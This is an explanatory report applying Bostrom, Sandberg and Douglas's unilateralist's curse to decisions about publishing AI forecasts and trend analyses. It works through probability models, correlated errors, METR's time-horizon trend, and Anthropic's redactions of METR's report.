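# The unilateralist's curse in publishing AI forecasts and trend analyses

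## How separate decisions to publish can go wrong together

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any well-meaning member can act alone on a private estimate that may be wrong. Three philosophers at Oxford developed the idea in the early 2010s with scientists, journalists and governments in mind. It applies to AI forecasting because several people can reach the same sensitive finding about how fast AI is advancing, and any of them can publish it.

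Suppose that ten forecasters work separately on the same trend, the length of the programming jobs that AI systems can finish unaided. The public believes that this length doubles about once a year, but each forecaster finds that it doubles every four months. Each then estimates the net effect on the world of publishing this finding, using a positive number for benefit and a negative number for harm. Nine of the estimates are negative (−6, −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2 and −1). The tenth forecaster's estimate is +2, so she publishes her chart.

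The average of the ten numbers is −2.8. If the ten had met and acted on that average, they would have kept the finding private. Instead, the finding is as public as if all ten had favoured publication, and the nine who held back may never learn how many others did the same. The tenth forecaster could still be right. But if the ten are about equally good judges and their mistakes are independent, the average is a better guide than the highest number, which is the one the tenth forecaster acted on.

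### Timelines, trends and the case for keeping quiet

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes several. In its August 2026 update, its member Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that no such AI is ever built.

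A trend analysis reports a pattern measured in past AI inputs or performance, such as the growth of training compute, the computation used to build a model. The most discussed example of late 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's researchers study internal data for eleven weeks. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

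Forecasters use trend analyses to update their timelines, sometimes within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the group had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change.

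Someone might want to keep such a finding private because a steep trend can intensify a race, either by showing investors where to put their money or by showing rival developers that they are falling behind. Publishing the details raises a further worry. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster.

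Governments and safety researchers can also learn from the same finding that they have less time than they had planned for. Most of the research happens inside the companies, so outsiders' information can be badly out of date. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues hurried their forecast out, accepting that it might contain modelling errors, because they wanted developers to pause or at least slow down.

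### Information hazards and unilateralist situations

The worry that favors secrecy is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular charts of AI progress greatly overstate what the systems can do in real work. If he is right, a steep curve could still do damage by misleading people, but that would be ordinary misinformation, not an information hazard. A timeline fits the definition awkwardly in any case, since nobody can call a probability distribution true or false on the day it appears, although the trend it is based on can be true.

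Bostrom also distinguishes between forms of hazardous information. Specific data can be dangerous, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous even without data, because knowing that something is possible may lead a capable developer to attempt it. Drawing attention to an idea already in print can also add risk, since an adversary would otherwise have to search through many unpromising options. A trend line contains no instructions, so any danger it poses probably comes from the idea it conveys and the attention it draws to that idea. The passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report are closer to dangerous data, at least by the company's account.

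The label "information hazard" marks a possible harm but leaves out the benefits of publishing, so it does not settle whether to withhold a finding. Bostrom's typology does not try to weigh the two. Knowing the value of publishing, or V, would settle the question. V is the true net effect, positive or negative, that making the finding public would have on the common good, and it is the same whoever publishes. Nobody can observe V beforehand, so the ten numbers in the story are estimates of it.

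The problem also depends on who is able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the term "unilateralist situation" for one in which each member of a group can undertake, or block, an initiative whatever the others think. The ten forecasters are in this situation because none of them needs permission to publish and none can stop another. The curse is the excess action that results when everyone in the situation simply acts on their own estimate. The situation does no harm by itself, and a group in it could avoid the curse by following a better rule.

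The curse is reversed when any one person can veto publication. A single pessimist can then keep a useful finding private, so too few such findings come out. The standard example of a veto is the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that the other four support. The arrangement between METR and Anthropic was somewhat similar. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so a sensitive passage was published only if METR wanted to include it and Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

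### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas first set out the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The name is slightly older, since the paper cites a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, of the same institute, with "the Unilateralist's Curse" in its title. *Social Epistemology* published the revised version in January 2016. Both versions propose a remedy, the principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation should act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's bias.

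"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" opens with a team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of the team think the result is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Except for the stakes, the case of the ten forecasters is the same.

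Bostrom and colleagues give some historical cases. In the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and each had kept it secret, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War and that breaking it was worth the help it might give to countries seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues decline to say whether the staff were wrong. They are more willing to fault Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin went ahead because he expected little harm and some hunting.

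The 2016 version adds a case that is closer to a forecaster's situation. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger the split, and he saw that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others were running similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb now outweighed his reasons for silence, and he confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account started the British bomb project. Later he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. He had been right about the physics but came to doubt his estimate of V, the value of disclosing it.

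These anecdotes show that the situation occurs outside thought experiments. But they are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often the curse occurs, and in most of them people still disagree about the value of the action. The case for a systematic bias therefore has to rest on reasoning that comes from the study of auctions.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten people bid at auction for a jar containing $100 in coins. Their guesses at its value range from $70 to $130 and average about $100. If each is willing to bid up to their own guess, the person who guessed $130 wins and will probably overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, says the winner should have taken it as a clue that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less.

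A larger group makes this worse because only the highest estimate has any effect in a unilateralist situation, and the highest among a hundred people is usually further above the truth than the highest among ten. The average estimate improves as the group grows, which helps a jury because it acts on something like the average. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, a large group of independent and moderately competent judges will tend to reach the right answer together. Bostrom and colleagues describe their own result as the obverse of this theorem.

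In the forecasters' case, V corresponds to the contents of the jar, and publishing corresponds to winning the auction. But the winning bidder loses her own money, while a misjudged publication harms everyone. The bidder also discovers her mistake as soon as she counts the coins, whereas the forecaster may never be able to tell that publishing was a mistake.

The second difference is that an auction normally ends in a sale, whereas someone publishes a finding only if the highest estimate of V is above zero. A few overcautious forecasters therefore do little harm when V is positive, since somebody else will probably publish, as they should. But if V is negative, one overoptimistic forecaster is enough to cause harm, however cautious the others are. The more people have the finding, the more likely it is that one of them will make this mistake. Publication is also hard to undo, and Bostrom and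 colleagues note that the curse is milder, though still present, when people can undo an action.

### Who decides, and why good intentions are no protection

When ten forecasters find the same trend, the one most optimistic about the effects of publishing it decides whether it becomes public. This optimism is not about AI or when it will arrive. The forecaster who publishes need not be the most alarmed or expect powerful AI soonest, and all ten could have identical timelines. For example, a forecaster who expects superhuman systems in 2027 may keep quiet for fear that a public chart would speed up the race, while a colleague who expects them in 2045 may post the same chart, thinking it harmless and useful to planners.

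In November 2026, McCandlish and Lifland and colleagues all believed that AI was speeding up AI research. McCandlish wrote, in the statement that ETV Bharat carried, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he still defended the redactions. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings as grave news and published within the week. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic was withholding technical detail and the forecasters were releasing a forecast, but it shows that their views about the speed of AI research did not determine their views about disclosure.

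The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every agent cares only about the common good, but they disagree about what would serve it. Real forecasters may also want credit for being first, and companies have products to protect (McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one of his reasons for the redactions). These motives can push a decision toward or away from publishing, but removing them would not remove the curse.

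The unilateralist's curse does not require biased individuals either. In the model, each forecaster is as likely to underestimate the value of publishing as to overestimate it, so any one forecaster's mistakes would balance out over many decisions. The group still leans towards publishing because the highest of the ten estimates always determines the outcome. If someone more scrupulous replaced the tenth forecaster, whoever then had the highest estimate would decide instead. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to blame the tenth forecaster. She followed the same rule as the other nine, which was to publish if publishing looked good, and her estimate happened to be the highest.

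## The probability that at least one forecaster publishes

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to derive a short formula for the chance that a harmful finding comes out when any one of several people can publish it. In the model, N forecasters have the same finding, and each estimates the value of publishing it. Each estimate equals the true value, V, plus an independent random error. A forecaster publishes only if their own estimate is above zero. The forecasters do not confer, and none of them considers why the finding is not already public.

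The result depends heavily on this last assumption. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formal result but objects that people often describe the curse as a problem for altruists in general, when it holds only for those who act naively on their own estimates. A more sophisticated forecaster would require a higher estimate before publishing. The naive case is still the place to start, because it shows how much correction is needed.

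### One forecaster's mistake

Suppose V is −1, so publishing would do harm. The unit is arbitrary, and only the size of the harm relative to forecasters' errors in estimating it matters. A forecaster will publish only if her error is greater than +1, which lifts her estimate above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or smaller. The probability p that one forecaster publishes a harmful finding is then

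p = 1 − F(−V)

V is negative here, so the −V inside the brackets is positive. It is the distance that the error has to cover.

Calculating p requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Because the mean is zero, forecasters have no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of errors fall between −1 and +1, and the rest are split evenly between those below −1 and those above +1. A forecaster publishes only if their error is above +1, so p is about 16%.

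A forecaster like this has decent judgment. If she alone had the finding, she would correctly keep it private 84% of the time.

### From one forecaster to ten

For a harmful finding to stay private, every forecaster must hold back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, the probability that all N do so is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. At least one forecaster publishes in all other cases:

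P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 16%, the probability that all of them hold back is 71% for two forecasters, 50% for four and 18% for ten. The table shows the consequences for a harmful finding (V = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V = +1).

| Number of forecasters | Someone publishes the harmful finding | Everyone holds back the beneficial finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
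| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 96.8% | effectively never |

The paper gives a figure only for four agents, and the other figures in the table are new calculations using its formula. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% "for just four agents". This slightly overstates the probability, since four agents give 49.9% and five are needed to pass 50%.

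The forecasters' individual judgment is equally good in every row of the table. Each forecaster deciding alone would keep the harmful finding private 84% of the time, but in a group of ten, at least one publishes it 82% of the time.

As the group grows, P approaches 100%, because any number below 1 shrinks towards zero when it is repeatedly multiplied by itself. Bostrom and colleagues note one exception in their 2013 version. If the harm is greater than the largest possible error, nobody will misjudge it badly enough to publish, and the finding stays private however many people have it.

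The more forecasters there are, the more harmful a finding must be before the group is more likely than not to keep it private. For one forecaster, any harm at all is enough. For five, V must be below about −1.13 (Bostrom and colleagues describe the halfway point on their graph as near −1). For ten it must be below −1.5, and for a hundred below about −2.5.

The ten forecasters in the opening example fit the same pattern. Their estimates averaged −2.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.25. If −2.8 was the true value and their spread was typical, at least one member of a group like theirs would publish about two times in three, so the tenth forecaster's chart was not a fluke.

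### Why good findings still come out

Now suppose V is +1. Each forecaster is as likely to make a mistake as before, but the finding stays private only if all of them are overcautious. For five forecasters, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

So the group almost never withholds work that should be published, but it often publishes work that should be withheld. Economists had already studied this trade-off inside organisations. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies with "polyarchies", in which separate decision-makers can each take on a project. Forecasters who can each publish alone form a polyarchy. In both structures, people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the structure determines how those individual errors add up. A polyarchy can still take on a good project that one person has wrongly rejected, but it also lets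 in more bad ones.

One could reply that a bias towards publication is harmless as long as the bad findings that slip through are only slightly bad. There is something to this. With five forecasters and V at −0.1, somebody publishes 95% of the time, but little harm follows. At the other end, a finding with V at −3 comes out less than 1% of the time, because misjudging it takes an enormous error. The 2013 version of the paper multiplies V by the probability of publication to get the expected result:

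expected value = V × (1 − F(−V)^N)

For five forecasters, the expected harm is about 0.1 when V is −0.1, about 0.6 when V is −1, and about 0.02 when V is −3, with the peak close to V = −1. Moderately harmful findings therefore cause the most harm on average, because they do real damage but fairly often look harmless to at least one forecaster.

The formula gives the chance that a harmful finding is published. Working out the chance that a published finding is harmful also requires an estimate of how common harmful findings are. If, for illustration, half of all sensitive findings have a value of +1 and half have a value of −1, then 84% of published findings are beneficial when one forecaster decides alone. The share falls to 63% with five forecasters and 55% with ten, at which point the fact that somebody chose to publish is almost no evidence of whether publishing was a good idea.

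### How far the highest estimate overshoots

The model also shows how far the highest of N estimates tends to exceed V. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for the expected size of the largest error, the second largest and so on. For the largest of N errors it reduces to

E = N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the probability that an error falls below x. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Any of the N forecasters could be the one with the largest error, which explains the N in front. If her error is x, then the other N − 1 errors must all lie below x, which explains the power of Φ. The integral then averages over every value that x could take.

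The highest of five forecasters' estimates is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above V, and the highest of ten is about 1.54 above. If V is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, those averages are +0.16 and +0.54. With four forecasters the highest estimate averages +0.03, which is almost zero, so the chance of publication is close to even.

The overshoot grows slowly after that. The largest of a hundred errors is about 2.5 standard deviations, so going from ten forecasters to a hundred adds only about one standard deviation to the top estimate. Even a large group therefore rarely produces an error big enough to make an extremely harmful finding look good. But the slow growth also means that halving a group does little to prevent publication of a moderately harmful finding. When V is −1, cutting the number of forecasters from ten to five still leaves a 58% chance of publication.

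### Disagreement matters as much as numbers

The calculations so far assume that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose instead that five forecasters estimate V more accurately, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An error of +1 is then two standard deviations above zero, and each forecaster makes an error at least that large about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes falls from 58% to 11%, which is lower than the 16% for a single forecaster with the original standard deviation.

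If the standard deviation is 2, an error of +1 is quite ordinary. Each forecaster makes one that large about 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes is 84%. Getting to the same figure by adding people, with the spread left at 1, would take a group of about eleven. (These are again new calculations. The paper keeps the spread fixed in its graphs of this effect.)

The number of forecasters is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Five people who have thought hard about the consequences of publishing and have good evidence about them may be a safer group than two who are guessing. The danger depends on the spread in their estimates of V, not the spread in their timelines.

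Armstrong gives a reason to expect wide spreads in the cases people worry about most. Extreme disasters are rare, so there is little data on them and people have to rely on models. Different people build different models and come to very different views, which he says makes the curse stronger.

The shape of the error distribution can also matter. A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, but they may be more common in real judgement. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails. With the same standard deviation of 1, it lowers the chance that at least one of ten forecasters publishes a finding worth −1 from 82% to 73%, but raises the chance for a finding worth −3 from 1.3% to 7%. If people occasionally make very large errors, the normal model will greatly understate the risk that the most harmful findings are published.

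Forecasters' errors might also be biased in one direction. In their 2013 notes, Bostrom and colleagues say that if people were generally too pessimistic about acting, the curse could be helpful because it would offset their excess caution, though they think this may be rare. If every forecaster underestimates V by 0.5 on top of their random error, the chance that at least one publishes a finding worth −1 drops from 58% to 29% for five forecasters, and from 82% to 50% for ten. This bias helps considerably, but the probability still rises with N.

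### When forecasters make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to exaggerate the effect is that forecasters' errors are independent. They read the same reports and may rely on the same few arguments about whether publicity speeds up a race. If one of those arguments is wrong, many of their estimates will be off in the same direction.

Two forecasters who have never met can overestimate V for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, describes it as a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Shared evidence, concepts and methods all make judgements correlate, even under a secret ballot.

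Shared errors reduce the chance that at least one person is wrong, even if no one becomes more accurate. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, considers two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong 4% of the time, exactly one is wrong 32% of the time, and neither is wrong 64% of the time. Sharing the errors makes it less likely that exactly one belief is wrong, and makes the other two outcomes more likely by equal amounts. If the two beliefs always fail together, both are wrong 20% of the time and neither is wrong 80% of the time, so the chance of at least one mistake falls from 36% to 20%.

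For a larger group, one can split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is private. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, write the split as

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The square roots keep the total spread at 1. Their model covers every rule of the form "accept if at least k members approve", and publication by any one forecaster is the case where k is 1.

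Suppose there are ten forecasters, with V at −1 and ρ at 0.5. If the shared part of their errors is zero, only the private parts can cause a mistake, and the chance that at least one forecaster publishes is 56%. If the shared part is one standard deviation too favourable, every forecaster's estimate starts much closer to zero, and the chance rises to 98%. If it is one standard deviation too unfavourable, the chance falls to 8%. Averaging over all possible values of the shared part gives about 54%, compared with 82% when the errors are independent.

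In this respect the ten forecasters behave like four or five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the probability falls to about 30%, the same as for two independent forecasters. As the correlation approaches 1, the probability approaches 16%, the figure for a single forecaster. Li and Hai prove this last result for any fixed group size and any value of k. The percentages for ten forecasters were calculated for this report using their equation.

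Research on language models suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is not extreme for judges who learned from overlapping material. Li and Hai measured a similar correlation using 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as deciding whether a computer program was correct. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of just under 0.6, and repeated runs of the same model were close to 1. This is weak evidence about forecasters, because a language model checking code is very different from a person weighing the effects of a publication.

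In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues write that real agents will probably have different starting assumptions, information that is not independent, and uncertainty about how many others there are. They add that including all this would make the model far more complex. Their numbers are best read as an upper estimate for a group of a given size and spread whose errors are positively correlated.

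Shared errors also make good findings slightly more likely to stay private. With ten independent forecasters, a finding worth +1 stays private about once in 100 million cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it stays private about once in 200, which is rare but not negligible.

### The contrast with a jury

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, majority votes become more reliable as the group grows, provided that each juror is right more than half of the time and their errors are independent. The forecasters meet both conditions, and each is right 84% of the time about a finding worth −1. If they followed a majority vote, a group of five would publish the finding about 3% of the time, and a group of nine 0.7% of the time. If any member may publish alone, the probability is 58% for five and 79% for nine.

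The same people with the same information can therefore be nearly always right or usually wrong as a group, depending on how they decide. Opposite errors partly cancel when the decision depends on the average estimate or a majority vote, but not when it depends on the highest estimate.

The more correlated the forecasters' estimates are, the more similar the two kinds of group become in their chance of publishing. The table shows the chance that a group of ten forecasters publishes a finding worth −1 under each rule, using the average estimate to represent the jury's decision.

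| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest estimate | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| The average estimate | 0.08% | 9% | 16% |

Shared errors, which can come from reading the same reports, help a group that acts on its highest estimate but badly hurt one that acts on its average. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. That number depends on how the group decides. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasters is only as accurate as the average of just under two independent ones. If any of the ten can publish alone, the 54% implies that they are as likely to publish a harmful finding as four or five independent forecasters.

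The difference is larger in large groups. When jurors' errors are correlated, adding jurors eventually stops improving the verdict, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share. On Li and Hai's formula, if each juror is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the majority of even an infinitely large jury will be wrong about 8% of the time. The chance that at least one forecaster publishes, however, keeps rising as the group grows, because each additional forecaster brings some private error, and eventually one of those errors will be large enough to lead to publication. A hundred forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 would publish a finding worth −1 about 84% of the time, slightly more often than ten independent ones.

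## When AI forecasting meets the model's assumptions

In the model, several people have the same finding, share the same goal, make independent mistakes and can only publish or keep quiet. Few real findings about AI meet all four assumptions. The growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish is a good test case because it has a public history and several organisations have given figures for it. Nobody has shown that publishing this finding did net harm, but the test does not depend on whether it did.

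*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) introduced the "time horizon" as a measure of AI models' ability. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In the first results, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

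In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This later update is closer to the opening example of ten forecasters because it showed that growth had sped up.

### Who else had the finding

By mid-2026, METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had all stated doubling times of three to five months. The sources of these figures suggest that they are not three separate discoveries, though a reader could easily take them that way.

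Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of "roughly every four months". This is almost certainly METR's trend repeated, since it appears under a heading about outside evidence, in a passage that goes on to cite METR's tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 4.2 months for software tasks, but according to a note, AISI got this by fitting a line to METR's results. AISI also tested models on its own cybersecurity tasks and found that the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

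Two other groups applied METR's method to cybersecurity. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes a project from June 2025, three months after METR's paper, that used five existing benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. Its estimates of human working time relied heavily on AI assistance. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later used ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

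| Source | Subject | Doubling time | Whose test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, since 2024 | 89 days | METR's |
| Anthropic | General | about 4 months | almost certainly METR's |
| AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | METR's |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | AISI's |
| *Extending cyber task horizons* | Cybersecurity | about 5 months | its own |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity, since 2024 | 5.7 months | its own |

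So the software trend has one original source, and the cybersecurity results are related findings that came after METR published its method. None of this is evidence that anyone else had the software trend before March 2025. If METR was alone, there was no unilateralist's curse at that point, only the ordinary risk that METR had misjudged the effects of publishing.

METR then enlarged the group by putting its data and analysis code online, and outsiders have been recalculating the trend ever since. *METR time horizons now 10x year* converted the January update into an annual growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings behind the chart, with AI writing nearly all the code. Publishing a forecasting method therefore increases the number of people who will have the next finding and will each have to decide what to do with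 it.

This growth has limits. Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had only six tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If only a few well-funded groups can test the strongest models, only those groups can be the first to report bad news about them.

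For findings from inside a company, the group is smaller still, at least officially. Only Anthropic's staff and METR's visiting researchers had the benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. But an organisation counts as one decision-maker only as long as its members keep to its decisions. If fifty employees have seen a chart and any of them could leak it, the number of decision-makers is closer to fifty.

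Many trend analyses could be published by any of a large group of analysts, but a single chart of this sort probably adds little to what investors and rival developers can already work out. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page listing the research group's findings, gives a doubling time of nine months for new AI computing capacity and seven months for the record capacity of a single data centre. Plenty of analysts could produce similar estimates from chip sales or construction records.

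### If somebody else is about to publish

The assumption that one publication is enough holds well for a number or a chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of METR's graph. The graph is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Once a chart has spread this widely, another forecaster achieves nothing by keeping the same finding private.

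A forecaster who is still deciding whether to publish has to consider what will happen if she doesn't. If somebody else will soon publish the same finding, her restraint only delays its release, and economists and philosophers would call her replaceable.

How long one person's restraint delays publication depends on the size of the group. Suppose each of the other people with the finding has a 5% chance of publishing it in any given month. If there is one such person, the finding will stay private for 20 months on average. If there are ten, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 40% a month, and the average wait is about two and a half months. One person's restraint therefore delays publication least in large groups, where the curse is strongest.

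Replaceability reduces the benefit of publishing as much as the harm, so it isn't a reason for her to publish. If the finding is harmful, publishing it today brings the harm forward by two and a half months, and if it is useful, publishing brings the benefit forward by the same amount. This lowers the stakes but usually doesn't change whether publishing is good or bad.

There are two exceptions. The next person to publish may do it carelessly, with a misleading headline and no error bars, so releasing a careful version now could be worthwhile even if total secrecy would have been better. A short delay may also matter a great deal in this field. If task lengths double every four months, a delay of two and a half months covers more than half a doubling, which could give a safety team useful time or deprive a government of it.

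The 2026 speed-up gives a rough idea of how long the public might wait if one group withheld its findings. METR published its faster figures on 29 January. In February, AISI estimated internally that its cybersecurity doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, from the 8 months it had estimated in November, and published this in May. If METR had kept its update private, the public might have learned from AISI about three months later that growth had accelerated. This is only a guess, because AISI might have hesitated longer without METR's example, and a cybersecurity trend would not have meant quite the same thing.

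The claim that "someone will publish it anyway" also needs evidence before it can justify publishing. If ten forecasters all believe it and publish for that reason, the finding comes out even if each of them would otherwise have kept quiet. A forecaster should be able to point to specific evidence, such as a rival group that has run the same tests or a draft already in circulation.

### What silence is evidence of

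Suppose instead that months go by and nobody else publishes. The others may have made the same finding and decided that releasing it would do harm, which would be a reason to doubt one's own judgement, or they may never have made it. A small Bayesian calculation shows how much the case for doubt depends on whether they did.

A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that publishing a finding would do good. For simplicity, the value of publishing, V, is either +1 or −1. As in the last section, anyone who has the finding and acts on their own estimate will publish 84% of the time if V is +1 and 16% of the time if V is −1. Different people's errors are independent.

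Now she learns that a colleague has had the same finding for a long time and has not released it. The chance that the colleague would hold it back is 16% if V is +1 and 84% if V is −1. She multiplies her odds by 16/84, which lowers them from 4 to 1 to about 0.75 to 1. Her confidence that publishing would do good drops from 80% to 43%.

If there is only a 20% chance that the colleague has the finding, the colleague's silence is likely whether V is +1 or −1. The probability is 83% if V is +1 (100% minus 84% of 20%) and 97% if V is −1, so her odds fall only to about 3.4 to 1, and her confidence to 77%.

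| Chance that each colleague has the finding | Her confidence after one colleague's silence | After nine colleagues' silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 50% | 72% | 6% |
| 20% | 77% | 50% |

Nine silences are therefore either crushing evidence against publishing or a moderate reason for doubt, depending on a number that she will usually have to guess. (Shared errors would weaken the evidence in every row.)

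The table assumes that each colleague's chance of having the finding is independent of the others', which is often wrong. A trend may be so easy to spot that everyone has the finding, or it may depend on such an unusual idea that nobody else does. If she gives each possibility 50%, nine silences lower her confidence only from 80% to 77%. The silence is mainly evidence that she alone has the finding. It lowers the chance that the other nine have it from 50% to about 4%, because nine people with the finding would probably not all have stayed silent.

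Publication delays make silence even harder to interpret. Between February and May 2026, AISI had a new cybersecurity estimate that it had not yet published. An outsider could have wrongly taken its silence to mean that it had no new estimate, or that it had one and thought it too dangerous to release. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it warns readers not to treat its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as complete. The version last updated in May listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR's stated policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. Its silence about a public model is therefore evidence of a backlog or a doubtful measurement, but hardly any evidence about V.

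Most organisations have no such policy. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released real-world usage data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic might think the data too sensitive, find it unflattering, or not have collected it in that form. It might also be slow, since its co-founder McCandlish promised in early November that the company's analysis would follow within weeks.

### Who publishes, and how

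Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. This is reasonable for releasing rabbits, but the effect of a publication depends partly on how much readers trust the publisher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's November report about Anthropic, observes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been making consistent claims for some time. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) People may have discounted the companies' claims as advertising. METR also gave more detail, so its credibility cannot explain the whole effect.

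The effect of a published figure also depends on how it is framed. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR included this figure but called it very weak evidence, because the staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much. The same figure would probably have had a different effect in a company's investor presentation.

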